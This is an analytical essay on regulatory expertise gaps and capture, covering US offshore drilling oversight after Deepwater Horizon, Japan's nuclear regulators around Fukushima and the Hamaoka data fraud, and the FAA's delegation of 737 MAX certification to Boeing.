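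The companies would have been responsible even under better regulation. The National Commission traced the immediate causes to mistakes by BP, Halliburton and Transocean, the rig's owner, and thought these revealed "systematic failures in risk management". But it found that complacency had affected both the government and the industry.

### Revenue and safety in one agency

Offshore oil and gas bring the US government billions of dollars a year. When an official leases more seabed or speeds up a permit, politicians can see the income. They can also see what it costs to delay a risky well, but if the delay prevents a blowout, nobody will ever know. An agency responsible for both revenue and safety tends to put its money and attention into revenue, even if nobody orders it to neglect safety.

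The commission concluded that combining the tasks "led inevitably to internal tensions and a confusion of goals" (quoted in Northey and Stevenson). It thought this had made MMS less effective and more open to outside pressure. Walter Cruickshank, who worked for the US offshore regulators for more than 40 years, told Northey and Stevenson that before MMS was broken up, offshore safety usually came up at the department's senior meetings only after an incident. This is one official's recollection, but it fits the commission's account.

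The agency's best-known scandal is weaker evidence about drilling safety. In 2008 Interior's inspector general reported that employees had accepted gifts, steered contracts to favoured clients, and used drugs and had sex with energy company employees, according to AP's *Trump administration to rejoin offshore drilling agencies* (2026). These employees worked in a programme that collected royalties as oil and gas and resold the fuel. They did not inspect rigs or approve wells. Another inspector general's report, in May 2010, described Louisiana inspectors who had accepted sports tickets and other gifts from companies. That report was more relevant to safety, but neither report concerned the Macondo approvals.

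The conflict of interest and the expertise gap probably reinforced each other, because an agency that measures its success by leases and royalties has less reason to ask Congress for engineers who might slow development. But it would be hard to show that revenue influenced any single decision at Macondo. The official who approved the deep cement plug lacked the knowledge to evaluate it, and would have lacked it even if the agency had collected no money.

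### Who knew how to stop the leak

After the blowout, the government's task changed from judging a company's plan for a well to stopping oil escaping from a broken one a mile underwater. US law made BP responsible for stopping the leak under federal direction, and BP and its contractors had the ships, robots and engineers.

MMS was the only federal agency whose job included understanding deepwater wells, but it never had more than about five people in Houston overseeing BP's attempts to contain the leak. One employee told the commission's staff that the industry had ten times the expertise MMS could bring to the problem. Two others said senior Interior officials had asked them what they would do if the government took over. Both would have hired a major oil company, according to Government Executive's *Federal oil rig inspectors hit for lapses preceding BP spill* (2010).

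The "ten times" remark was one person's impression about containing a deepwater blowout, which the industry did not know how to do either. BP took 87 days to stop the flow, after several failed attempts. Because the remark was about containment, it does not show how much MMS knew about reviewing permits, but it does show that the government could not have taken over the work without hiring another company from the same industry.

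The government did find experts elsewhere. Energy Secretary Steven Chu led a team of scientists, many from the national laboratories, who questioned BP's plans and asked for better measurements. When BP closed a new cap on the well in July, the pressure was lower than expected, which might have meant that oil was leaking underground. A hydrologist at the US Geological Survey worked overnight on a model showing that the well could be intact, and the government let BP keep it shut. The scientists knew little about oil wells at first and needed weeks to learn, so a government can borrow experts this way during a long emergency, but not when it has to decide on a permit in an afternoon.

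### What the commission proposed

On 19 May 2010, before President Obama had set up the National Commission, Interior Secretary Ken Salazar ordered MMS to be divided into separate bodies for leasing, safety and revenue. In its January 2011 report, the commission called for further reforms to both the structure of oversight and the way officials made decisions. These were meant to secure regulators' "political autonomy" and "technical expertise", along with full consideration of the environment.

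The commission recommended that Congress create an independent safety agency inside Interior, separate from leasing and with its own enforcement powers. Its director would have technical expertise and serve a fixed term that did not end with a change of president. The commission also wanted the government to use industry fees to recruit more engineers, train them better and pay enough to compete with companies for them. It did not think better regulation would be enough by itself, and urged companies to police themselves too.

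The commission also wanted the specific rules updated. Its first recommendation, as listed in the National Academies' *Advancing Understanding of Offshore Oil and Gas Systemic Risk* (2023), was that US safety rules should be at least as rigorous as those of peer oil-producing nations. It based part of its argument on accident records. From 2004 to 2009, offshore workers' death rate per hour worked was more than four times as high in US waters as in European waters, although many of the same companies operated in both. The comparison does not isolate the effect of regulation, since the work and the way countries count deaths may differ, but it makes it harder to argue that the companies could not have done better.

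### The break-up

Salazar replaced MMS with a temporary bureau in June 2010. A new Office of Natural Resources Revenue took over revenue collection. In 2011 the department divided the remaining functions between BOEM, the leasing bureau, and BSEE, the safety bureau.

The safety bureau gained less independence than the commission wanted. BSEE and BOEM reported to the same assistant secretary, and Congress never created an autonomous safety agency. But the split made safety more visible. Cruickshank told Northey and Stevenson that having a separate bureau put a safety official in the regular meetings between bureau heads and the department's political leadership.

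The new structure did not supply the missing knowledge. GAO reported in 2012 that Interior's capacity to identify and evaluate risk "remains limited", which raised doubts about whether it was sending inspectors to the right places. BSEE did expand its training. Its successor now has a national training centre with more than 145 courses, according to the Interior Department's *Budget Justifications and Performance Information Fiscal Year 2027* (2026).

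The department continued to strengthen the separation for some years. In 2023 it moved responsibility for offshore wind safety from BOEM to BSEE (Schuler, 2026, *Trump Administration Moves to Reunify Offshore Regulators Split After Deepwater Horizon Disaster*).

### The merger of 2026

In April 2026, Interior Secretary Doug Burgum announced that the two bureaus would merge into the Marine Minerals Administration, and he completed the merger legally with an order on 10 July. A secretary's order had also split the bureaus originally, so the department could reverse the split without a vote in Congress.

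The merger undoes only part of the post-2010 separation. Under Burgum's order, the revenue office remains independent, which Interior says is to avoid conflicts of interest, but leasing and safety again have a single director. Interior does not accept that combining them creates the same kind of conflict. It argues that reviews of the disaster mainly blamed the companies' operational failures rather than how MMS was organised.

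That is a selective account of the commission's findings. The commission blamed the companies for the immediate causes, but it also called for fundamental reform of the regulator's structure. Interior's stronger argument is that many of the rules it adopted after 2010, such as stronger standards for blowout preventers and mandatory safety management systems, remain in force.

Interior expects the merger to save on duplicate managers and computer systems, and to let it review plans and permits in one process. The National Ocean Industries Association, which represents offshore developers, told AP that two agencies with overlapping duties could produce inconsistencies and delays. A merger might also ease a shortage of specialists if the same engineers could advise on both leasing and safety. But Juliette Kayyem, a former homeland security official who worked on the response to the spill, told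 Northey and Stevenson that the push for licensing tends to overwhelm safety when one agency does both. She also thought that making safety rules efficient missed their purpose, which is partly to slow things down.

Four Democratic lawmakers asked GAO in July to investigate whether the Interior Department was "collapsing the firewall between resource development and independent safety oversight" (Northey and Stevenson, 2026, *Dems request probe of offshore agency reorganization*). Cruickshank takes a middle position, that a single agency can give safety a high priority if its leaders want to, but that separate bureaus made this easier.

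The staff is also shrinking. BSEE expected to have 560 employees at the end of September 2025, according to its government shutdown plan (BSEE 2025). The 2026 budget covered the equivalent of 559 full-time staff at BSEE and 537 at BOEM, according to the Interior Department's *Marine Minerals Administration* (2026). The 874 posts proposed for 2027 would be a third fewer than the two bureaus' 1,304 in 2025.

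The division that inspects facilities, reviews permits and runs oil and gas leasing would shrink from 827 posts to 579 over those two years. Offshore wind accounts for 40 of the 143 posts it would lose in 2027. The Interior Department also plans to hire six more engineers to review permits in the Gulf more quickly, and it plans to explore using AI to analyse hazards.

The department has fewer offshore structures to inspect than it once did. It now oversees nearly 1,300, and it carried out more than 10,500 inspections in fiscal year 2025. But as in the years before Macondo, the number of facilities is a poor measure of how difficult the work is. The Gulf's oil output has risen over the past decade from 1.1 million barrels a day to nearly 2 million, and Interior expects companies to drill more in zones of high pressure and high temperature. The fall in the number of structures also hasn't freed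 up inspectors everywhere. BSEE itself acknowledged that a shortage of available inspectors put "real strain" on its New Orleans district in 2025.

The merged agency has until April 2027 to decide its structure, including who will have authority over safety enforcement. It lost its first acting director, Matt Giacona, within two months. In August, Patteson (2026) reported in *Trump's head of offshore leasing leaving for Halliburton* that Giacona was leaving for Halliburton, which had cemented the Macondo well.

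## The regulator relies on the operator's knowledge: Fukushima

Some MMS inspectors depended on company staff to explain the equipment they were inspecting. The dependence was more basic in Japan, where nuclear regulators relied on power companies for reasons to leave the safety rules unchanged.

On 11 March 2011 a magnitude 9 earthquake cut the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant off from the electricity grid. Emergency generators started, but about 50 minutes later a tsunami flooded most of them, and three reactors melted down for lack of cooling. The plant's operator, Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), had known since 2008 of a calculation that a tsunami could reach 15.7 metres at the site, which was 10 metres above sea level. TEPCO had built no defences against a wave of that size, and the regulators had not required any.

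The commission that Japan's parliament set up after the accident concluded in 2012 that "the lack of expertise resulted in 'regulatory capture'", meaning that the regulators had come to serve the industry instead of the public. This can happen without anyone planning it. Suppose a regulator cannot analyse a hazard itself, so it asks the companies to do so and adopts their conclusion that no new rule is necessary. If new evidence of the hazard appears later, the regulator cannot tighten the rules without admitting that the plants it approved were not safe enough, which could bring lawsuits and shutdowns. It now has its own reasons to defend the companies' conclusion, and hiring experts at that point may not change its mind.

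### An agency inside the ministry that promoted nuclear power

The Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA), created in 2001, was part of the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI), which also promoted nuclear power. A second body, the Nuclear Safety Commission (NSC), wrote safety guides and reviewed NISA's work. *Lessons From Fukushima* (2013) compares the four main Japanese inquiries, set up by the cabinet, parliament, a private think tank and TEPCO. The private inquiry found that NISA and the NSC had no clear division of labour, so neither was plainly responsible for a review.

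Japanese ministries typically move career officials to a new post every few years, and NISA staff rotated through METI in the same way. The private inquiry thought the civil service's preference for generalists made it hard to accumulate technical knowledge. It also found that the power companies had far more money and know-how than the regulators.

Nobuaki Terasaka, who headed NISA in 2011, had a degree in economics. On the evening of the accident, he and other officials could not adequately answer Prime Minister Naoto Kan's questions about the state of the reactors and the relevant law, according to the cabinet-appointed inquiry's *Executive Summary of the Final Report* (Investigation Committee on the Accident at Fukushima Nuclear Power Stations, 2012). Terasaka later told the parliamentary commission that he had left a deputy with more technical knowledge at the prime minister's office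 and returned to the agency.

Kan had experts with him the next day when he asked whether pumping seawater into a reactor could restart the nuclear chain reaction. Terasaka's deputy was there, as were a senior TEPCO engineer and the NSC's chairman, a former professor of nuclear engineering. None gave an appropriate reply, and the government committee wrote that "None of them assumed the job of an expert."

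NISA got much of its technical analysis from the Japan Nuclear Energy Safety Organization (JNES), a separate public body that also carried out some inspections. To estimate tsunami heights, NISA relied on a method that the Japan Society of Civil Engineers published in February 2002. The parliamentary commission found that power companies had been improperly involved in developing the method and that NISA had accepted it without examining whether it was valid.

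The government committee put more weight on NISA's lack of staff. The agency exchanged only a few people with the International Atomic Energy Agency and the US regulator, and it put domestic business ahead of international meetings. Heavy workloads also helped delay the use of probabilistic safety assessment, which estimates how likely different accidents are. But the committee found that the regulators knew they needed to update national guides to match international standards and mostly failed to do so.

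### Companies explain why a rule is unnecessary

A reactor needs cooling even after it shuts down, and most cooling systems need electricity. In a 1990 guide, the NSC nevertheless told designers they need not consider a long loss of all alternating-current power, because they could expect the grid connection to be restored or the emergency generators to be repaired. From 1991 to 1993, an NSC working group reviewed whether this was still reasonable.

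The parliamentary commission found that the NSC told the companies they did not have to consider such a blackout, because it was unlikely and other measures were in place. The NSC then asked the companies to write a report explaining why they did not have to consider it. The guide was still in force, unchanged, when the tsunami hit.

NISA did not exist yet, so its staffing cannot explain this decision. The NSC could call on some of Japan's leading nuclear engineers, and it had chosen its conclusion before it asked the companies for arguments to support it. A regulator may reasonably ask an operator for data on how often the grid fails, but it then has to judge the risk itself. The NSC seems to have lacked the will to question the companies more than it lacked the ability.

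### A 15.7-metre estimate

In July 2002 another part of the government, the Headquarters for Earthquake Research Promotion, gave the first official warning about tsunamis. It said an earthquake of about magnitude 8, of a type that causes large tsunamis, could happen anywhere along a long stretch of the Japan Trench, including off Fukushima. The civil engineers' method, published five months earlier, had assumed that no such earthquake would happen there.

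In September 2006 the government revised its earthquake safety guide, and NISA told companies to check their existing plants against it. The checks had to cover any tsunami that could reasonably be expected during a plant's life, even if its probability was very low. *TEPCO and its governance*, Okuyama's chapter in a ten-year review of the accident, uses court records to reconstruct what TEPCO did next.

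TEPCO's civil engineers decided around December 2007 that they should use the 2002 warning. In spring 2008 a TEPCO subsidiary calculated a maximum tsunami height of 15.7 metres, and the engineers began studying a breakwater and a sea wall. Their managers were sceptical, and one later told prosecutors that defences against such a wave had seemed unrealistic. On 31 July 2008 Sakae Muto, the deputy head of the nuclear division, decided that TEPCO would ask the Japan Society of Civil Engineers to study the warning and would keep the old design height in the meantime.

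Makoto Takao, who managed the engineers' group, testified that the decision made him lose heart. A subordinate expected the new study to confirm the danger, since there was no technical evidence against the warning. Another manager saw the decision as "buying time". In 2009 the engineers proposed a team from several departments to plan tsunami defences, and the company rejected that too. Most of these details became public only during trials between 2017 and 2019, so the 2012 inquiries reached their conclusions without them.

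TEPCO therefore had people with the expertise that NISA lacked, but its managers overruled them. A regulator that relies on an operator's knowledge usually hears the view of the managers who sign the submissions, and those managers may disagree with the engineers who did the calculation.

### What NISA knew, and when

TEPCO did not give NISA the 15.7-metre estimate until 7 March 2011, four days before the accident, according to the government committee's interim report. In September 2009 it had told NISA about a separate calculation, based on a great tsunami in the year 869, that produced waves of nearly 9 metres, but NISA ordered no work. Waves of that height would not have reached the main buildings but would have flooded the seawater pumps on lower ground near the shore, which the reactors needed for cooling.

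NISA had known about the danger in general for much longer. In August 2002, soon after the Headquarters published its warning, the agency asked TEPCO to calculate what such an earthquake could do at Fukushima. TEPCO's staff objected for about 40 minutes, according to an email that emerged in court years later, and NISA dropped the request. In 2006 TEPCO told a study group of NISA and JNES staff that a tsunami one metre higher than the ground at one of its reactors could knock out all power there. NISA asked companies to reconsider their tsunami defences, but the parliamentary commission found that the agency published nothing about this and kept no record.

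TEPCO also delayed the earthquake upgrades. It was supposed to finish its checks in 2009 but privately postponed the final reports until January 2016. Scientific American quoted the parliamentary commission's finding that TEPCO and the regulators knew the plant needed reinforcing, but that the regulators left the company to act "autonomously". TEPCO had done none of the required work on the three reactors that melted down.

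The earthquake delay may not have affected the accident. *Lessons From Fukushima* shows that three of the four inquiries attributed the damage to the tsunami, and only the parliamentary commission thought the shaking might have damaged vital equipment, at Unit 1. The tsunami delay probably mattered more, but that is disputed too. In 2022 Japan's Supreme Court ruled that the government was not liable to evacuees, reasoning that a sea wall based on the 2008 calculation would probably have failed. The real earthquake was far larger than the one in the calculation and sent the water from a different direction. One of the four judges dissented, partly because TEPCO could also have made the buildings watertight. The protection from watertight doors or a generator on higher ground would not have depended on predicting the wave's direction correctly.

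### Lack of knowledge or lack of will

The lack of expertise that the parliamentary commission described explains some of this record. NISA could not judge the civil engineers' method, or did not try. In 2002 TEPCO talked the agency out of a calculation that NISA could have commissioned from someone else. An agency with its own tsunami specialists would have been harder to dissuade and might have produced its own version of the 15.7-metre estimate years earlier.

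But much of the commission's evidence concerns dangers that the regulators already understood. Its fuller account of capture, which Suzuki quotes at length in *Creating the “shape of this country”*, attributes capture mainly to shared interests. Regulators and companies had both assured the public that nuclear power was safe, so both wanted to avoid lawsuits and shutdowns. The operators worked through their lobby group, the Federation of Electric Power Companies, to weaken or delay new rules, and the regulators went along.

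In one case the regulator knew more than the operator. After the terrorist attacks of September 2001, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission issued new guidance on severe accidents. According to *Lessons From Fukushima*, TEPCO's inquiry complained that NISA had never passed the guidance on and that doing so might have helped limit the accident. TEPCO had a motive for blaming NISA, but the parliamentary commission made the same criticism.

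The other inquiries give more support to the idea that expertise was missing. The government committee recommended that a new regulator develop specialised skills and get an adequate budget and staff. Parts of its reports suggest that it thought the old regulators lacked the size, technical knowledge and authority to stand up to the companies. But it did not explain why both the regulators and the companies believed that a severe accident could not happen in Japan, or discuss their close ties. It also had no legal power to make anyone cooperate, and it held its hearings in private. The parliamentary commission held public hearings and had stronger powers, so it was better placed to uncover collusion.

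Politics may also have influenced what each inquiry looked for. The Liberal Democratic Party, which had governed during most of Japan's nuclear expansion, feared that the cabinet's committee would blame its governments, so it pushed for a parliamentary inquiry. The resulting commission was harsher than the cabinet's committee about Prime Minister Kan's intervention in the emergency, but also about the collusion that had developed under earlier governments, so its conclusions do not simply follow party lines.

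The commission's chairman, Kiyoshi Kurokawa, gave a third explanation in his message introducing the English version, where he traced the disaster to Japanese habits such as "reflexive obedience" and a reluctance to question authority. The Japanese version of the message was vaguer and did not directly name culture as a cause, according to *Lessons From Fukushima*, which set the message aside because it did not necessarily represent the whole commission. Scientific American called the English message "curiously abstract". The political scientist Gerald Curtis objected in the Financial Times that blaming culture lets individuals escape responsibility.

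The trial evidence also counts against the cultural explanation. TEPCO's civil engineers questioned authority twice, and particular managers turned them down. MMS operated in a very different culture, yet it too accepted voluntary measures for nearly twenty years instead of imposing a rule it knew it needed. The expertise gap probably made NISA easier to persuade, but NISA's interest in keeping reactors running better explains why it did not act on what it knew.

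### The Nuclear Regulation Authority

In September 2012 Japan replaced NISA and the NSC with the Nuclear Regulation Authority (NRA). The prime minister appoints the NRA's five commissioners with parliament's consent, and the NRA makes decisions independently of ministers. It is attached to the Environment Ministry, so METI no longer oversees the regulator. The law also restricted NRA staff from moving back to ministries that promote nuclear power, so that they would not worry about offending a future employer. One of the first commissioners was Kunihiko Shimazaki, a seismologist who had led the work on the 2002 earthquake warning.

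The NRA started with about 500 staff, compared with about 3,000 at the US regulator, according to *Lessons From Fukushima*. The United States had about twice as many reactors, so its regulator had nearly three times as many staff per reactor. A Japanese government panel called for more expertise at the NRA in March 2013. A year later the NRA absorbed JNES, which added several hundred technical staff and roughly doubled the NRA's size. The JNES specialists, who had advised NISA from outside, now worked for the regulator itself.

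The NRA holds its discussions with companies in public. Its first chairman, Shunichi Tanaka, told the ten-year review that private talks would make people suspicious, and that companies "couldn't say anything peculiar" with the public watching. Press reports later said that commissioners and officials had met privately to settle a policy on volcanic ash before the public session. Suzuki thought the reports, if true, undermined the NRA's claim to be open.

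The review's main criticism was that the NRA had replaced capture by the industry with isolation from it. Suzuki describes its approach as "homework" regulation: the NRA sets detailed requirements, the company meets them, and both treat the result as safe. Companies then have little reason to look for hazards that the NRA has not listed, and because few people trust them, they can hardly suggest better rules in a public meeting. The review warned that very strict rules might replace the old myth of safety with a new one. It recommended that the NRA set safety goals, let companies choose how to meet them, and hold a real dialogue with them.

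George Apostolakis, a former commissioner of the US regulator, told the review that the NRA was "really killing the industry" with expensive demands. Fifteen reactors had nevertheless restarted by 2026, according to *Japan's Nuclear Power Plants in 2026* (2026). The review relied partly on interviews with power company executives, who stood to benefit from easier rules. Its warning about unlisted hazards is more convincing than its remedy of goal-setting rules and closer dialogue with the companies. Goal-setting rules would increase the NRA's need for experts, and closer dialogue could recreate NISA's dependence on the companies.

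The NRA has shown that it can refuse an operator. In November 2024 it formally rejected the Tsuruga 2 reactor because the operator, Japan Atomic Power, had not dealt with the risk from possible active faults underneath it, as ABC News reported. This was the NRA's first rejection under the post-Fukushima standards. Japan Atomic Power had also altered a document in a safety review without telling the NRA, which inspected the company in 2020.

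### Manipulated earthquake data at Hamaoka

Chubu Electric Power's Hamaoka plant lies about 200 kilometres west of Tokyo, in an area where seismologists expect a huge earthquake. The company applied in 2014 and 2015 for the safety reviews it needed to restart two reactors. One of the most important figures in the reviews was the strongest shaking the reactors would have to withstand.

To estimate it, a company simulates an earthquake many times under different conditions, each producing a different seismic wave. Chubu told the NRA that it had generated 20 sets of waves and picked the one closest to the average. Its employees had actually picked the wave they wanted and then chosen 19 others that made it look average, according to Xinhua's *Investigation confirms data fraud by Japanese nuclear plant operator* (2026), a summary of a report by a committee of outside lawyers. The committee examined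 225 suspect assessments and found false explanations, concealment or other improper practices in at least 208.

Even an excellent seismologist could have missed this, because the wave Chubu chose really was close to the average of the 20 it submitted, and nothing in those 20 would have revealed the ones it had left out. To detect the trick, the NRA would have needed the records of every simulation or a new set of its own. Suppose, for illustration, that Chubu's wave was weaker than 80% of those the method produces. If the NRA had run 20 simulations and kept them all, about four would be expected to produce waves weaker than Chubu's. If Chubu's wave were average, the expected number would be ten, and the chance of getting ten or more is only about 0.3%. New simulations would therefore probably have exposed the problem, provided that the NRA had modelled the earthquake in the same way.

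The manipulation began by 2012 at the latest, according to World Nuclear News' *Chubu withdraws restart applications for Hamaoka units* (2026). Staff felt pressure from senior managers over restart delays, and managers dismissed whistleblowers' warnings in 2019 and 2021. The NRA broadly approved Chubu's estimate of the strongest shaking in September 2023, according to The Japan News' *Hamaoka Nuclear Plant Restart Likely Delayed by Improper Earthquake Data* (2026). Hiroshi Yamagata, a professor of safety engineering, told the newspaper that such data requires highly specialised knowledge, and that weak internal checks may have allowed misconduct to grow.

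A whistleblower tipped off the NRA in February 2025. Chubu Electric admitted the fabrication to the NRA that December, after the NRA had confirmed it, according to the Associated Press' *Japan’s nuclear watchdog halts plant’s reactor safety screening over falsified data* (2026). The NRA paused the review in January 2026 and sent five officials to inspect the company's headquarters. In July it said that Chubu had overwritten data after the investigation began, according to Jiji Press' *Chubu Electric Suspected of N-Plant Data Fraud Cover-Up* (2026). NRA chairman Shinsuke Yamanaka suspected a cover-up and told reporters there had been "malicious intent", Nuclear Engineering International reported.

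The NRA pursued the company publicly while the government was pressing for more nuclear power, so this does not look like capture. But the NRA, though more independent and technically stronger than NISA, still approved a crucial figure because it relied on the operator's account of how it had calculated the figure. The NRA also received a tip from someone who knew about Hamaoka. NISA never got such a tip about the tsunami risk at Fukushima, where TEPCO's engineers took their concerns to their own managers.

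In September Chubu said it would withdraw both applications, and its president and chairman resigned. METI, which still promotes nuclear power, ordered the company on 6 November to improve its operations, according to The Straits Times' *Japan nuclear plant operator Chubu Electric ordered to improve operations*. *Chubu Electric Submits Improvement Plan over Hamaoka Scandal* (2026) reports that the company submitted its plan on 26 November and announced disciplinary action against seven former executives. Chubu asked the president at the time of the misconduct to return half of six months' pay, and said it would have a former head of its nuclear civil engineering department return half of two years' salary.

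## The regulator delegates checks to the manufacturer: the Boeing 737 MAX

At Hamaoka, Chubu Electric did the calculations and the regulator approved them. When the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies an airliner, the manufacturer's employees also do much of the approving. Unlike the private evaluators that some AI developers hire to test their models, these employees work for the company whose product they are judging, and they act on the government's behalf.

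Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners that the FAA had certified in this way crashed within five months, killing all 346 people on board. Lion Air flight 610 fell into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, 13 minutes after leaving Jakarta. Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed on 10 March 2019, six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa. On both flights, software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) repeatedly pushed the nose down. FAA engineers did not fully understand MCAS until after the first crash, according to *Watchdog highlights ‘weaknesses’ in FAA oversight* (Gates, 2021), a newspaper account of an audit by the Transportation Department's inspector general.

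### Who approves what

The FAA issues three main kinds of certificate. A type certificate approves a design, a production certificate allows a manufacturer to keep building it, and an airworthiness certificate confirms that one finished aircraft matches the design and is safe to fly. Before the FAA approves a design, someone must make many smaller decisions, called findings of compliance, that a particular part or function meets a particular rule. US law lets the FAA delegate these findings to qualified private people, but the FAA remains responsible for the result.

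For decades the FAA delegated checks mainly to individual engineers at the manufacturers, whom it supervised directly. In 2004 it introduced a rule that let it delegate to whole organisations instead, under a programme called Organization Designation Authorization (ODA). The company selected the employees who acted for the FAA, known as unit members, and followed an FAA-approved procedures manual. According to the *Aviation Safety Whistleblower Report* (2021), written by the Democratic staff of the Senate Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation, the FAA then concentrated on checking the company's system and supervised individual engineers less. From 2012 an industry advisory group pressed for more delegation, and by 2015 the FAA and industry had adopted targets for it.

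On the 737 MAX, the FAA still decided which safety rules applied. It used documents called issue papers to negotiate with Boeing over unusual features, approved the flight tests, and made the findings it had chosen to keep for itself. Boeing's unit members could make the other findings.

The FAA delegated more of the checks to Boeing as the project went on. A certification plan sets out how a manufacturer will show that part of an aircraft meets the rules. At the start, the FAA let Boeing's unit accept about 40% of the MAX's certification plans, and it later handed over more, according to the Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019). The FAA had set up this review after the crashes. Its 28 members came from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities, and a former head of the US accident investigation board chaired it. Delegating the acceptance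 of plans did not seem to be common at other companies. The checks that the FAA first kept and later delegated to Boeing included those on the safety documents for MCAS.

It makes sense for a regulator to keep more of the checks at the start, when it knows least about the design, and then delegate those that turn out to be routine. But the MAX's design kept changing between June 2012, when Boeing applied for the certificate, and March 2017, when it received it. A document that looked routine when the FAA delegated its review could become important a year later.

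### An office of 47 and a unit of 1,500

The FAA's Boeing office in Seattle had 47 staff, including 25 engineers and technical project managers. Boeing's authorised unit had about 1,500 people, or 60 for every FAA engineer or technical project manager in the office. The Joint Authorities Technical Review counted slightly fewer FAA staff in 2019, with 45 people, including 24 engineers, only six of whom were senior. The office assigned two technical staff to each of Boeing's five airliner programmes, and some of them were new engineers with little certification experience.

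The same engineers had to review the work the FAA had kept and audit the unit that did the rest. Each document they retained left less time to supervise the unit, so a busy office had a reason to delegate that was unrelated to safety. The panel recommended that the FAA have enough experienced engineers that a shortage would no longer limit how much work it could keep.

The ratio of 60 to one can work, because delegation is meant to spare the regulator from repeating all the work. Twenty-five people can supervise 1,500 if they know which few documents to read, which requires either their own understanding of the design or frank advice from the people doing the checks.

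Boeing's procedures made frank advice harder to get. Unit members had to try to settle concerns inside Boeing's unit first. Boeing's guidelines let them contact FAA engineers directly only to clarify a written FAA method, and they then had to give the unit a summary of the conversation. Some unit members also lacked independence from the design work. World of Aviation quoted the inspector general's finding that the same Boeing engineer had sometimes worked on a design and then approved it for the FAA.

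### MCAS changes and its safety assessment does not

The MAX had larger engines than the previous 737, the Next Generation, and they changed how the plane handled. In tight turns at high speed, it risked breaking an FAA rule on how the controls must feel to the pilot. Boeing added MCAS to fix this. When a sensor showed the main wings meeting the air at too steep an angle, MCAS brought the nose down by tilting the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail that keeps the nose balanced.

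Flight tests then showed that the MAX also behaved unacceptably when close to stalling at low speed, so Boeing extended MCAS to cover this. Revision C of the software requirements contained only high-speed values, revision D added the low-speed ones, and the FAA certified the aircraft with revision E. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found no documented risk, failure or safety analysis of the software after revision C.

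Boeing had decided that high speed was the critical case, so extending MCAS to low speeds did not require a new analysis. This had some logic, because a given movement of the stabiliser has more effect at high speed. But at low speed MCAS has to move the stabiliser further, and the extension brought it into the range of ordinary flying. The panel's chairman described a change from "a relatively benign system to a much more aggressive system".

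The rules for updating old designs made the change easy to miss. Boeing certified the MAX as a new version of an aircraft that the FAA had first approved in 1967. Under the Changed Product Rule, the company had to assess the parts it changed and the parts those changes affected. Boeing had not changed the sensor that measured the wing's angle, and MCAS did not affect the sensor, so nobody had to reassess it, even though MCAS now depended on it. The software could not compare sensors to reject a false reading, and both crashes appear to have begun with a false reading.

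The FAA relied on Boeing to identify significant changes, and Boeing did not list MCAS as one. Boeing's engineers did not consider it new, partly because a version was already flying on a military tanker based on the 767. The panel disagreed because MCAS worked very differently on the MAX.

Many of the MAX's certification documents were revised from those for the previous model, and the description of MCAS was scattered among them, so different people at the FAA knew different things about it. The FAA pilots who flew the MAX in the summer of 2016 knew that MCAS now worked at low speed. Boeing mentioned this to other FAA staff in briefings but played it down, according to the inspector general. The FAA group that decided what training pilots needed was not fully aware of MCAS, because it had been removed from the draft flight manual during certification. The engineers who might have reviewed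 the hazard analysis got only a summary, too late to influence the design, and Boeing kept the underlying assumptions in internal documents.

Boeing also analyzed how several failures might combine. For the angle sensors, the analysis covered only what Boeing thought was the worst case, in which one sensor failed and the other gave a false reading. Boeing already rated that combination as catastrophic, so it did not update the analysis when it added MCAS. A single false reading had been less severe before MCAS, and Boeing never examined how much worse MCAS made it. European regulators had recommended that Boeing submit the analysis for certification, but it remained an internal document.

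### The four-second assumption

Boeing's main protection against an MCAS fault was the pilot. FAA guidance tells test pilots to wait three seconds after they recognise a fault before correcting it, and manufacturers often assume another second for recognising it. They seem to have turned this instruction for test flights into a design assumption that any pilot will respond correctly within four seconds. MCAS moved the stabiliser at 0.27 degrees per second, so before the pilot responded it would move

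0.27 × 4 ≈ 1.1 degrees

which Boeing thought a pilot could easily overcome. A pilot who took eight seconds would have to deal with about 2.2 degrees.

Boeing used an even smaller movement, 0.6 degrees, when it tested how the MAX flew with the stabiliser out of position. It got this figure by multiplying three seconds by the ordinary electric trim rate of 0.2 degrees per second. The MCAS rate would have given 0.8 degrees.

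The Joint Authorities Technical Review found no study supporting the four-second assumption. The three-second part of it dates back at least to 1968, when crews watched the autopilot constantly. The FAA's own studies had found that private pilots could take many seconds, and sometimes minutes, to recognise and respond to a fault. A NASA study found that working airline pilots also took much longer than the guidance assumed, even when they expected the event.

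Unlike test pilots, the pilots on the two accident flights did not know which fault was coming. The false sensor reading that set off MCAS would also have set off other alarms, which Boeing's analysis did not properly take into account. The pilots also could not have read about MCAS in the flight manual. Boeing had assumed that MAX pilots would be experienced on the previous 737, but the first officer on the Ethiopian Airlines flight had gone straight to the MAX.

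MCAS also activated repeatedly. Boeing had judged that several activations would be no worse than one, because the crew would return the aircraft to balance after each. But if the crew corrects only part of each movement, the remainder accumulates. Suppose each activation moves the stabiliser 2.2 degrees and the pilot reverses 1.5. After three rounds the stabiliser is 2.1 degrees out of position, nearly twice the movement that Boeing had considered safe. Recovery also gets harder, because the wheel for moving the stabiliser by hand becomes stiffer as the aircraft speeds up and the stabiliser moves further out of position.

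Boeing's probability calculation had a similar weakness. The rules required the probability of a "hazardous" MCAS failure to be no more than 1 in 10 million. Boeing multiplied the probability of the failure by a 1 in 1,000 chance that the aircraft would be in an unusual range of flight conditions, so the system itself had to meet a standard of only 1 in 10,000. The panel objected that the 1 in 1,000 figure was meant for choosing which flight tests to run and was not a standard way to show that a system was safe. This adjustment is especially hard to justify for a fault that could occur, and twice did, during an ordinary climb after take-off.

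### What informed FAA staff might have done

The Joint Authorities Technical Review judged that if FAA technical staff had known the details of MCAS, they would probably have required an issue paper, because MCAS used the stabiliser in a way the rules did not cover, to change how heavy the control column felt. The further analysis for that paper would probably have shown that the stabiliser could overpower the elevator, the hinged surface on the tail that pilots use to raise and lower the nose. The panel also believed that more FAA involvement would probably have made the design safer.

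This judgement was made with hindsight by people who did not see what Boeing had told the FAA in its briefings, but the FAA's behaviour after the first crash supports it. In early January 2019, FAA staff began asking Boeing detailed questions about MCAS. They concluded in a report that an independent reviewer could not have understood from Boeing's safety assessment how MCAS worked or how it might interact with other systems. So FAA engineers could tell that the assessment was inadequate once they looked at it.

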